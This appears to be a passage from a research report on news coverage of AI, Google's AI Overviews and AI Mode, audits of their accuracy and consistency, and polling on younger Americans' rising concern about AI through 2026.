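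*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examines eight newspapers, one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The earlier research included almost no tabloids. The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, just before ChatGPT. Eleven coders read 1,588 of them and noted who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Business people and scientists together supplied two-thirds of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists.

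The study also shows that automated counts can mislead. The researchers ran older kinds of software on the same newspapers, and it put politicians at 32.8% of the voices because it counted everyone an article named, whether or not they had expressed a view. Human coders judged most positions on progress and the economy favorable to AI, while the software classified most as unfavorable because it missed the context of the words. GPT-4o handles context better than those programs, but a small gap between two automated tone scores still doesn't mean much unless people have checked a sample.

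Neither the coders nor the software could count how often extinction came up, because one category, "boon and bane", covered both predictions that AI would save humanity and predictions that it would destroy it.

Critics of the coverage often worry more that it promotes AI than that it predicts doom. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* draws on several studies to argue that the coverage is industry-led and generally positive. It cites the institute's 2018 research, in which nearly 60% of British articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers hand-coded 498 articles from 2025 on AI in Danish companies. They recommend that journalists quote more types of sources, test companies' promises in practice and give more space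 to AI's limitations and the barriers to using it. These recommendations would suit a press that trusted business too much. However, the study covers only business reporting, where one would least expect to find stories about extinction.

### Conflicts and incidents in 2026

Coverage of AI became more negative in the first half of 2026, mainly because of events and disputes that were already under way. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed 6,006 articles from that period, published by 500 leading outlets in 45 countries and regions. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. Sanchis works for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage, and wrote the report to advise public relations departments.

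Some of that change may come from the sample. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), its 2025 study covered 12,000 articles from only 37 countries and regions. Adding eight more could shift the average even if no newspaper had changed its tone, but that alone probably doesn't explain a doubling of the negative share.

CARMA tracked 16 story lines, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control". Neither made the top four in the first half of 2026. Those were AI as a "productivity miracle", the need for "guardrails", AI as a "trusted partner" and the "arms race" between the United States and China. The most common objection was a broad group of ethical concerns (32%), followed by job losses (13%) and monopoly power (9%). Sanchis reports that journalists stressed the loss of human oversight most in 2025, then turned in 2026 to more immediate dangers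 such as cybercrime, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the military use of AI and export controls was one of the biggest stories of those months. In 2025 Anthropic had received 4% of the coverage of AI companies, compared with 22% for OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had received 4% of the coverage of AI leaders, compared with 33% for Sam Altman. Both became much more visible in 2026. Sanchis attributes this to the company's actions finally matching its talk about safety, but it is at least as likely that a fight between a company and the Pentagon is more newsworthy than a company's statement of its values.

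Two headlines that Sanchis quotes show how differently newspapers could frame AI in war. One, for an explainer on the "clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic", presented the issue as a disagreement about who sets the terms. The other presented it as a moral issue, reporting that the pope had condemned "AI-directed warfare" for leading to a "spiral of annihilation". This second headline is about people using AI to kill other people, though a reader skimming it might take it for another prediction that AI will wipe out humanity. People using AI to kill is closer to what most respondents told Quinnipiac worried them more.

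Chief executives were still prominent commentators, making up almost half of those in the 2026 articles, and they generated the most positive coverage of AI. But the 6,300 people CARMA surveyed in 19 countries rated them among the least trusted sources on AI. Academics were the most trusted, and their comments were more balanced and often critical. Journalists also began to link executives' announcements about AI with layoffs, so executives who had promised higher productivity featured prominently in stories about lost jobs.

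The share of survey respondents who trusted AI rose from 26% to 30% while the coverage became more negative. More than a third expressed some comfort with autonomous weapons, even though newspaper coverage of them was overwhelmingly negative. These results make it hard to argue that opinion closely follows the tone of the news, but trust might have risen further with friendlier coverage.

The media also reported more AI mishaps each year. Booth (2026), in TIME, cited the AI Incident Database, a collection of media reports that volunteers help compile. Reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The rise from 2022 to 2024 was 2.25-fold, whereas coverage of AI as a whole grew at least fivefold within months of ChatGPT's release. Incidents may therefore have become more numerous without taking up a larger share of AI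 news. The database depends on what journalists choose to report, so the rise doesn't prove that AI caused more harm.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and AI-generated images and video. Some themes made up a growing share of the reports, some a shrinking share, and the share of others rose and fell. A theme's share can shrink even while the number of incidents in it grows.

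A reporter covering an incident can name a victim and a date, and there is often a company that has to answer questions. The 2023 warnings of extinction had none of these, so a journalist following them up could do little more than ask another expert. Warnings from current and former employees fall somewhere in between, because a reporter can ask what they saw at work even though the catastrophe they fear hasn't happened. Such warnings from Anthropic staff made headlines in September 2026, three months after CARMA's data end.

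## 2024 to 2026: AI answers in search, and where young people get their news

Counts of newspaper articles measure what journalists published, but someone under 30 may never open a newspaper's website and may instead see the same story in an Instagram clip or in AI-written text at the top of a Google search. The University of Oxford's *Young audiences are redefining how they consume news, new Reuters report argues* describes a review by the university's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which covered research on 18- to 24-year-olds from 2013 to 2025. The reviewers concluded that young people still follow the news but have moved from news websites to social media, video platforms, independent creators and AI tools.

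### Social video, chatbots and search

The institute also publishes the Digital News Report, a yearly international survey. In the 2026 edition, 54% of people got news online through social media and video, 52% from television and 51% from news websites, according to a summary by CLEAR Europe. Social media was the most popular route to online news among under-35s. Instagram was a news source for 42% of young people, and TikTok for 36%.

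Young people who get their news on social media may still see newspaper reporting, because social media users often see posts from established news organizations. A warning about AI in the Guardian can reach a 20-year-old who has never visited the Guardian's website. But the platform's software, rather than an editor, selects the clips that person sees. Allaham and colleagues found that 2.8% of articles about AI on news websites mentioned existential risk. The share could be far higher or lower in the AI coverage that someone sees on TikTok.

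Chatbots are a much smaller source of news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. The most common use was asking a follow-up question about the news (42%), and people very interested in news used chatbots for it more than others did. So a young person who asks ChatGPT about an AI scare has probably read or watched something about it already.

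*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives American figures from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

| Share of US adults who | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever read AI summaries in search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |
| Ever use chatbots to search for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| Ever use chatbots to get news | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
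| Have heard a lot about AI chatbots | 66% | 52% | 35% | 20% |

Under-30s are no more likely than people in their thirties and forties to get news from a chatbot. In every age group, far more people read AI summaries in search results than get news from a chatbot, although the figure for summaries includes anyone who has ever read one. The biggest age gap is between people over 65 and everyone else. Under-30s were more negative about AI's future than people aged 30 to 49 in the same survey, but the two groups were about equally likely to read the summaries, so the summaries probably don't explain the difference.

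Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results. It cites the finding in its risk assessment *Google Search* (2026).

None of these surveys asked where people get their news about AI in particular. Kelley and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, and social media came first even then, but that was three years before ChatGPT.

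### How Google builds a results page

Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, according to Silva (2026), in *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy*. Its results page used to be mainly a ranked list of links. It now comes together in several steps:

1. Someone types a query. Since May 2026 the search box has also had a button for AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search.
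2. Google's software determines whether to show an AI Overview, the company's name for its AI search summary. Google says it shows one when this would add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the answer. It holds summaries back on sensitive or fast-changing subjects, but doesn't publish the exact criteria.
3. If there is to be a summary, the software retrieves web pages related to the query. A version of Gemini, Google's own AI model, writes a short text from them, with links to the sources.
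4. The ordinary links go below the summary. Advertisements may go above or below it.
5. For breaking news, Google often leaves out the summary and shows "Top Stories", a box of articles from news outlets.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that almost 30% of the websites cited in Google's AI summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. Since May 2026, each summary has had a chat box underneath that takes the user into AI Mode. Google now sometimes opens an AI interface instead of the list of links, according to Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026).

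Many people read the AI summary and don't click through to a website. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew analysis in which users clicked an ordinary link in 8% of visits that included a summary and 15% of those that didn't. Some of this gap could arise because Google shows summaries for simple questions that need no further reading. A randomized field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem, and in it the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary links by 38%.

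Google has also used AI to write headlines in Discover, its feed of suggested articles. In one example from Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, the headline was that the US had reversed its ban on foreign drones, but the article reported the opposite. Google replied that these titles are only for "trending topics". People who read only the headline could believe a false story that no newspaper published.

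### How often a summary appears

In one of several audits of Google's AI summaries, Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at an Australian research centre, analysed more than 17,000 results for political and news searches on phones and computers. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly half included a summary, although Google had suggested it would limit them for hard news.

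Aral and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the same 12,000 real searches from 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025, so changes in what people type can't explain changes in the results. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026, each in a browser with no history.

| Audit | Searches | Place and date | Share with a summary |
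|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | Fixed mix of topics | US, 2024 | 42% |
| Aral and colleagues | Same searches | US, 2025 | 67% |
| ADM+S Centre | Political and news | Australia, 2025 | Nearly half |
| Xu and colleagues | All trending topics | US, 2026 | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending politics | US, 2026 | 7.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending technology | US, 2026 | 18.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending questions | US, 2026 | 64.7% |

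The fall from 67% to 13.7% doesn't mean that Google cut back on AI answers in 2026, because the two figures come from different mixes of searches. Half of the trending searches were about sport, and just over half were only one or two words long. Aral and colleagues' mix had fewer searches like these and included sets of full questions.

The wording of a search greatly affects whether Google shows an AI summary. Summaries appeared for only 3.4% of two-word trending searches, but for 84% of questions beginning with "how" and 34 of the 35 beginning with "can". A teenager may therefore get a list of links for "AI extinction" but a written answer for "can AI kill everyone". This is only a guess, since the 35 questions covered whatever was trending and Google may treat human extinction as a sensitive subject.

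In the Australian audit, searches on long-running political issues produced fuller summaries than searches about current news. If Google handles searches about AI the same way, someone looking up today's warning from an Anthropic employee would mostly see news articles, while someone asking whether AI is dangerous would see a summary written by Gemini.

Google can also change its approach to a whole subject without announcing it. Aral and colleagues found summaries on 1% of Covid searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. They link the jump to President Trump's executive order ending federal efforts against misinformation online. Their two snapshots were a year apart, and summaries spread to most other subjects that year, so the jump could equally reflect Google's growing confidence in its summaries. However, summaries on health searches as a whole increased by only 42% in the seven countries that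 already had them.

### How accurate and consistent the summaries are

Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 summaries into 98,020 claims and used an AI model, Grok, to compare each claim with the pages the summary cited. The pages supported 89% of the claims. For 4.1%, the pages contradicted the claim or disagreed with one another, and for 7.0%, the researchers found no support in the text they could retrieve. An average summary had 13 claims, so one or two of them would lack support. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98.

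An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. About a seventh of the citations were to posts on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which the researchers didn't retrieve, so some of the 7.0% may have had support there. Google says that its summaries generally don't make things up the way other AI systems do. An 11% failure rate doesn't refute this comparison, but it means a careful reader would have to check the sources.

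Two of the audits had opposite results on the quality of those sources. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cited more low-credibility websites than traditional search did. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with an average credibility score of 0.73 for cited websites and 0.65 for ordinary links, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two audits used different website ratings and different searches, and Xu and colleagues could score only about 60% of the cited pages. For technology, the subject closest to AI, their average scores were lower, at 0.63 for cited websites and 0.58 for ordinary links.

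The same search can also produce different summaries. When Common Sense Media repeated identical searches on historical facts, 43% of the answers differed in ways that mattered, such as accuracy or depth. Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, audited 4,480 election searches and found that summaries appeared inconsistently and sometimes favored one framing over another.

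This variation makes it harder to study what young people have read. Researchers can look up the Daily Mail's headlines from 2023, but not the summary that a particular 19-year-old saw last March. AI Mode can also draw on a user's email, photos and calendar if the user allows it. Silva worries that two people who ask the same question will no longer have enough information in common to argue about it.

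### What Common Sense Media found with child accounts

Between May 19 and July 1, 2026, Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode with accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. The testers recorded more than 2,600 interactions and found no meaningful difference between the two ages. They rated the features an "unacceptable risk", mainly because of how they handled children in distress. In 214 cases that called for a hotline or a medical referral, AI Overviews provided one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%.

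The news tests are more relevant to what young people learn about AI. AI Overviews and AI Mode each gave fully accurate answers about events of the previous few days only about 75% of the time. When asked about events that had not happened, AI Mode rejected the false premise about 80% of the time, and AI Overviews only about half the time. Asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data, AI Overviews described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. A teenager who asked about a false rumor of an AI disaster could get similar confirmation, although the testers didn't try this.

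Of more than 2,100 citations the testers checked, 29% came from forums, social media and video platforms. The testers also argue that a summary of many sources keeps the points most of them repeat and loses the dissent. On AI risk, a summary could omit a warning from an uncommon source or a sceptic's reply to a common warning, depending on which pages the software retrieved.

Google rejected the findings. A spokesperson told Axios (*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026) that the testers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that the company couldn't recreate the results. The first objection is partly fair, because the testers wrote the prompts to look for failures, so the percentages don't measure how often children's ordinary searches go wrong. The second is weaker, because answers vary from one search to the next. Google had also told Common Sense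 Media that it had already made changes to address some of the prompts, which would make the original results harder to reproduce. Common Sense Media has a possible conflict of interest, because its testing institute takes money from makers of some of the products it evaluates.

Parents can block Google Search altogether, but they can't keep the search engine and turn off its AI features.

### When the company that sells AI describes AI

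Google sells Gemini, which also writes the answers that millions of people see when they ask Google about AI. Readers would want to know about this conflict of interest even if every answer was correct. OpenAI has the same conflict when people ask ChatGPT whether OpenAI's products are dangerous.

Google has a harder time claiming that it only points to what others have written when it shows a summary instead of a list of links. In June 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google responsible for an AI Overview that falsely linked two German publishers to fraud, as *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* describes. The ruling is preliminary, according to eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It*. If other courts agree, an AI Overview about the dangers of AI would count as a statement by Google, which makes AI itself.

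Google's interests could make such a summary too reassuring or too alarming. A company selling AI to schools and offices would want people to feel safe with it. But the head of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and critics such as Marche think companies gain when their products seem powerful enough to be frightening.

There is some evidence on whether Google favors its own services, but none on whether its summaries favor AI. YouTube, which Google owns, was the most cited website in Xu and colleagues' audit, with 5.5% of citations. A study of German health searches also found that summaries cited YouTube most. Google told the Guardian that AI Overviews selects high-quality material in any format, and that findings from German searches don't apply elsewhere, according to Patient Safety Learning. YouTube is one of the largest websites, so it could come first without favoritism.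 Video and social platforms together made up 14% of citations, compared with 41% of ordinary links.

Google has answered criticism of its summaries' accuracy and safety, but it doesn't seem to have said publicly how it handles this conflict of interest. Newspapers have a conflict of interest too, because they lose readers and advertising income when people stop at a summary. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026) covers a study of more than 600 articles in which Google, technology journalists and search marketers described the summaries in markedly different ways.

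### What an audit of searches about AI's dangers would need

None of these audits reports separate results for searches about the dangers of AI or for autocomplete suggestions, and there seems to be no published audit of either. The closest is the 2021 image-search audit, which used only the neutral query "artificial intelligence".

A good audit would start by collecting young volunteers' real searches, with their permission, and sorting them into subjects such as jobs, loss of control and extinction. Researchers would then run each search many times, from different places and on accounts of different ages, because answers vary so much that one result reveals little. This is feasible, since AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch and the University of Zurich analysed more than 170,000 automated searches during a single referendum campaign, according to Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews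 shape Swiss democracy*.

Coders who didn't know which search engine had produced a text would then record whether it mentioned extinction, what likelihood it gave, and whom it cited. They would also compare each summary with its sources. A summary that left out or softened a warning in the cited pages, or that was more alarming than those pages, would be evidence of a slant. Experts disagree about the risk of extinction, and this comparison would let coders look for slant without having to decide how great the danger is.

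Testing for the conflict of interest takes a comparison between companies. Microsoft sells an AI product called Copilot and runs the search engine Bing, which also gives AI answers. Let $s_{G,\text{Gem}}$ be the share of Google's answers about Gemini that mention a serious danger, $s_{B,\text{Cop}}$ the share of Bing's answers about Copilot that do, and so on. Then calculate

$$D = (s_{G,\text{Gem}} - s_{G,\text{Cop}}) - (s_{B,\text{Gem}} - s_{B,\text{Cop}})$$

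If Google's answers are milder than Bing's about everything, that difference cancels within each bracket, and if Gemini has fewer known problems than Copilot, that cancels between the brackets. A negative $D$ would mean that the engines' answers tend to be milder about their owners' products, though it wouldn't identify which company was responsible. With $n$ answers for each of the four combinations and shares near 50%, the margin of error on $D$ is about $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, so 400 answers each (1,600 in all) would give a margin of about 10 percentage points. The answers should come from many differently worded questions, because 400 repetitions of one question would show only how the engines answer that question.

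Researchers would need to study autocomplete separately. They could type "will AI" or "is AI going to" and record the suggestions after each letter. Google bases its suggestions partly on what other people search for, so a frightening suggestion could reflect public worry as well as add to it.

Even a thorough audit would not show how the summaries affect opinions. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI summaries on mock results pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. Researchers could repeat it with summaries about AI risk and recruit enough people under 30 to compare the effect on them with that on older adults.

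## 2021 to 2026: How adults under 30 became as worried as their elders

By 2026, adults under 30 had become as worried about AI in general as people over 65, and they were more likely than any older group to expect it to harm society. Polls record these changes in opinion, but they can't show how much search summaries or news clips influence young people.

### Pew's question, year by year

The longest record comes from Pew's question about the use of AI in daily life. The table gives the share of respondents who chose "more concerned than excited", using data from McClain and Park. The last row is the gap in percentage points between the oldest and youngest groups.

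| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gap, 65 and over minus 18–29 | 12 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. This looks like a period effect, since all ages were affected at once. From 2024 to 2026, however, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and by 4 among people aged 30 to 49. It showed no net change among people over 65 and fell by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64.

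The national figure barely moved after 2023 because the rise among young adults roughly offset the fall among people in their fifties and early sixties.

The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 has received much less attention than the rise among the young, and McClain and Park don't explain it. It leaves under-30s 8 points more concerned than this group. In 2021 worry rose steadily with age, but in 2026 it is highest among the youngest and oldest adults and lowest among those aged 50 to 64.

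### Age, period or cohort?

The gap between younger and older adults shrank from 20 points to 4 in two years, which is probably too much for sampling error to explain. The simple model of age, period and cohort effects can't explain it either, because in that model the gap between two ages depends only on $\alpha - \gamma$, the age effect minus the cohort effect, and should be the same in every poll. Something after 2024 must have affected the young far more than the old.

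Turnover in the age bracket can't explain this 16-point rise, since only about two of its twelve birth years changed between 2024 and 2026. To produce the rise, newcomers would have to be 96 points more concerned than the people they replaced (16 ÷ (2/12)).

Turnover in the under-30 group matters more over the full five years. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were 13 to 17 in 2021, too young for Pew's poll of adults, so it is unclear whether they were already worried when they turned 18 or became worried later.

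A rough calculation suggests that people who were already adults in 2021 became much more worried, even if today's newest adults are more worried still. The people who were 18 to 29 in 2021 are now 23 to 34, so seven of their twelve birth years are in the youngest bracket and five are in the next one up. If concern is even within each bracket, about 53% of them are now more concerned than excited ((7 × 55 + 5 × 51) ÷ 12), up from 31%. If instead 70% of today's 18- to 22-year-olds are more concerned, the figure for 23- to 29-year-olds must be about 44% for the bracket to average 55%, and the figure for the 2021 group is still about 47%.

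This leaves two explanations that the polls can't yet separate. The events of 2024 to 2026 may have been most alarming for people at the start of their working lives, whatever year they were born. In that case, their concern should ease as they settle into careers, and the next set of 20-year-olds may or may not share it. Or something about this generation may have made it react more strongly, and its members will stay more worried as they age. Concern among people in their thirties should then climb once Gen Z starts to turn 30, which none of its members has done yet.

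### Less excited and angrier, but no more anxious

Pew asks people to compare their concern about AI with their excitement, so a person can move to "more concerned" just by becoming less excited. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Pollsters have to ask about each feeling separately to find out whether young people became more afraid.

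Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026 for *The AI Paradox* (2026), with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. Gallup recruits its panel of adults at random, and it reached the 14- to 18-year-olds through parents on the panel. Respondents said whether they agreed that AI made them feel each of five emotions. The 2025 figures in the table come from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

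| AI makes me feel | 2025 | 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not asked | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | About the same as 2026 | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Anxiety, the closest of the five emotions to fear, didn't rise. On this evidence, young people became angrier and less enthusiastic over the year. That may explain much of the 8-point rise in Pew's figure for under-30s between 2025 and 2026, because someone who became less excited but no more worried would give Pew a different answer.

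Among daily users, too, excitement fell by 18 points and hope by 11, while anger and anxiety did not change significantly. The share of Gen Z who use AI daily was steady at 22%, so nearly all of the 9-point increase in anger must have come from the other 78%, whose anger would have risen by about 11 or 12 points (9 ÷ 0.78). Gallup claims in its closing pages that "negative sentiment is rising even among frequent users", but its figures for daily users show only that positive feelings fell. The sample probably included only about 350 daily users, though, so a small rise in their anger could have gone undetected.

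The large difference between daily users and non-users doesn't show that using AI calms people down, because people who are angry about AI may choose not to use it.

Gallup's Zach Hrynowski told Axios that the anger may come from AI worsening the prospects of entry-level workers. Gallup's figures on work are consistent with this: among Gen Z respondents with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. But Gallup didn't ask people why they were angry, and the same data offer other possible reasons. Eight in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that AI tools would make learning harder. The share who agreed that AI helps them work faster fell by 10 points to 56%, which seems closer to disappointment with a product than fear of it.

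### What they expect AI to damage

Young adults stand out most when pollsters ask about AI's consequences. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. They also found that 37% of under-30s expected AI to affect them personally in a negative way, compared with 28% of the oldest group.

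Older people were also more likely to be unsure, with 21% saying so on the question about society against 8% of the young. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures were 52% of the young and 44% of the old, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. Older people therefore seemed more optimistic partly because more of them had no opinion. Views on speed were similar across age groups, with between 61% and 65% of each saying AI was advancing too quickly.

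A newer poll gives a clearer result. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October 2026 whether AI was good or bad for society. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of adults under 30 said it was bad, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those aged 40 and over.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact people expected AI to have on particular areas of life over the next ten years, and the table shows the share in each age group who expected a negative one. Areas with an asterisk come from the February–March 2026 survey and the rest from June–July.

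| Area | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap between youngest and oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 72% | 72% | 68% | 64% | 8 |
| Employment and jobs | 69% | 57% | 60% | 50% | 19 |
| Environment | 67% | 53% | 41% | 35% | 32 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 60% | 63% | 57% | 9 |
| Accuracy of news online | 63% | 52% | 51% | 43% | 20 |
| Household utility costs* | 53% | 43% | 31% | 25% | 28 |
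| Creative arts* | 53% | 50% | 38% | 32% | 21 |
| Mental health* | 53% | 55% | 40% | 41% | 12 |
| Education and skills | 51% | 44% | 37% | 29% | 22 |
| The economy* | 45% | 44% | 32% | 29% | 16 |
| Medical research* | 25% | 19% | 12% | 9% | 16 |

The youngest adults were the most negative, or close to it, about AI's effect on every area listed. A quarter of them even expected AI to harm medical research, the one area where most Americans expect it to help. This suggests that many respondents have a general opinion of AI that affects each answer, so a high figure for the creative arts, for example, doesn't mean that art is why they dislike AI. The differences between areas are better evidence of their reasons.

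Privacy worries people of all ages, and the 8-point age gap on that issue could be due to chance. The widest gaps are on the environment and utility costs, both well above the average of about 18 points. Among under-30s, 49% expected a *very* negative effect on the environment, compared with 16% of people over 65. Older people were more often unsure about the environment (23%, against 5% of the young), but a gap of about 25 points remains when unsure respondents are excluded.

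Concerns about the environment and utility bills are probably linked because the data centers that run AI use a great deal of electricity and water. In the June–July survey, 70% of under-30s opposed building new ones in their area, compared with 57% of people over 65. Opposition had risen in about four months by 12 points among under-30s and 16 points among people over 65. Allaham and colleagues found that news websites rarely mention AI's environmental harms, so young people probably heard about them elsewhere.

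The Annenberg list didn't include human extinction or loss of control over AI, so these tables can't show where such fears would have ranked.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

Polls differ on whether young adults are the most pessimistic age group about AI's effect on jobs. In March 2026 a Quinnipiac University poll found that 81% of adult Gen Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 71% of Millennials, 67% of Gen X (born 1965 to 1980) and 66% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964). Pew asked in June whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 73% of under-30s said yes, almost the same share as among people aged 30 to 49 (74%) and 50 to 64 (72%).

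Wording may partly explain the difference between the two polls. "Job opportunities" will make a 22-year-old think of applications and interviews, while the number of jobs in the country over 20 years is more abstract. Quinnipiac interviewed only 1,397 adults of all ages, so chance may also have widened its gap. In both polls, most young adults expect fewer jobs. In Pew's data this is partly a recent change. In 2024, 61% of under-30s expected fewer jobs, and they were less pessimistic than people aged 50 to 64.

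Yet young adults are not especially afraid of losing the jobs they have. In the Annenberg survey of February–March, 29% of under-30s were worried that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Only 13% of the under-30s said they weren't working, so students and the unemployed don't explain the gap. Among people with work, the figures are about 33% and 48%.

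One possible explanation is that many people in their early twenties work in shops, restaurants and other places where a chatbot can't replace them, but fear that AI will take the office jobs they hope to get later. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), a survey of 2,040 people aged 18 to 29, offers some support for this. Forty-four percent expected AI to take opportunities away from them, and 14% expected it to create more. College graduates were somewhat more pessimistic (49%) than people without a degree who weren't in college (42%), as one would expect if the fear is mainly about office work, but the difference is small. The survey also found a broader worry about work, with 41% expecting AI to make it less meaningful and 14% more meaningful.

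In the Axios youth poll of August 2026, 61% of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 said they knew nobody whom AI had replaced, 24% knew somebody affected, and 3% had lost a job because of AI themselves. For most of them, the fear of AI comes from something other than a layoff in their own circle, such as the news, social media, or a long job search that failed for reasons they can only guess at.

The most recent data come from the autumn 2026 Harvard poll, which surveyed 2,024 people from September 30 to October 7. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% saw AI replacing jobs as a serious threat to their long-term financial security. The 59% from a year earlier isn't comparable because it was about job prospects and included people who called the threat minor.

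The autumn poll also helps show how salient AI is, because it asked about several threats at once. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that 79% considered rising prices and the cost of living a serious threat, while 68% said the same of large corporations' power and 68% of trade wars. AI was close behind. But respondents could call every item serious, so the poll doesn't show how many would put AI first.

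### Weapons and surveillance

Gen Z is also much more opposed than older Americans to military uses of AI. Quinnipiac found that 69% of Gen Z opposed the military using AI to select targets and 24% supported it, while Americans born from 1928 to 1945 supported it by 47% to 32%. Quinnipiac also found that 58% of Gen Z opposed AI surveillance for security purposes, compared with 36% of baby boomers.

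It is unclear how much of this concerns AI. Young people may simply be more suspicious of the military, and Quinnipiac didn't ask about target selection by human officers for comparison. Still, this is one of the few times young people's answers concern machines helping to kill people, which is closer to what the researchers mean by an existential threat than losing an internship is.

### The young use AI more and trust it more

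But young adults are also more familiar with AI than older ones, and in some ways friendlier to it. In Pew's February survey, 66% of under-30s used chatbots, compared with 23% of people over 65, and 31% used them every day, compared with 7%. Quinnipiac found that 26% of Gen Z thought they could trust AI-generated information "most" or "almost all" of the time, as did 25% of Millennials, 15% of baby boomers and 6% of the oldest group. General concern hardly differed between generations, with 78% of Gen Z, 81% of Millennials and 82% of baby boomers very or somewhat concerned. Gen Z respondents were also the least likely to say they were "not excited at all" about AI.

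Young adults' pessimism is harder to explain because under-30s use AI more than people over 65 do. In the Annenberg survey of June–July, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of those who used it often, so one would expect the young to be more hopeful. If pollsters compared young and old people who use AI equally often, the age gap would probably be wider than the one they report. This is an inference, since the published tables don't break down age by use.

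People can also trust a chatbot's answers and still dread its effects. A student who has watched a chatbot finish an assignment in ten seconds may have more reason to expect one to take over an accountant's work than someone who thinks chatbots mostly get things wrong.

Young adults' trust in AI also depends on the use. In the 2025 Harvard poll, 52% trusted it for school and work tasks, but only 25% trusted it for medical advice and 18% for mental health support. Still, Gottfried and colleagues found that 27% of under-30s had asked chatbots for medical advice and 20% for emotional support.

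Young people show little sign of expecting to share in any economic gains from AI. In the Annenberg survey of February–March, 16% of under-30s thought AI would be good for the economy, compared with 21% of people over 65, a gap well within sampling error. The most optimistic finding about young people comes from Gallup's survey of school pupils, but it reflects confidence in themselves more than in AI. In that survey, 56% thought they would know how to use AI in daily life after high school, up 12 points in a year.

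### Young people in other countries

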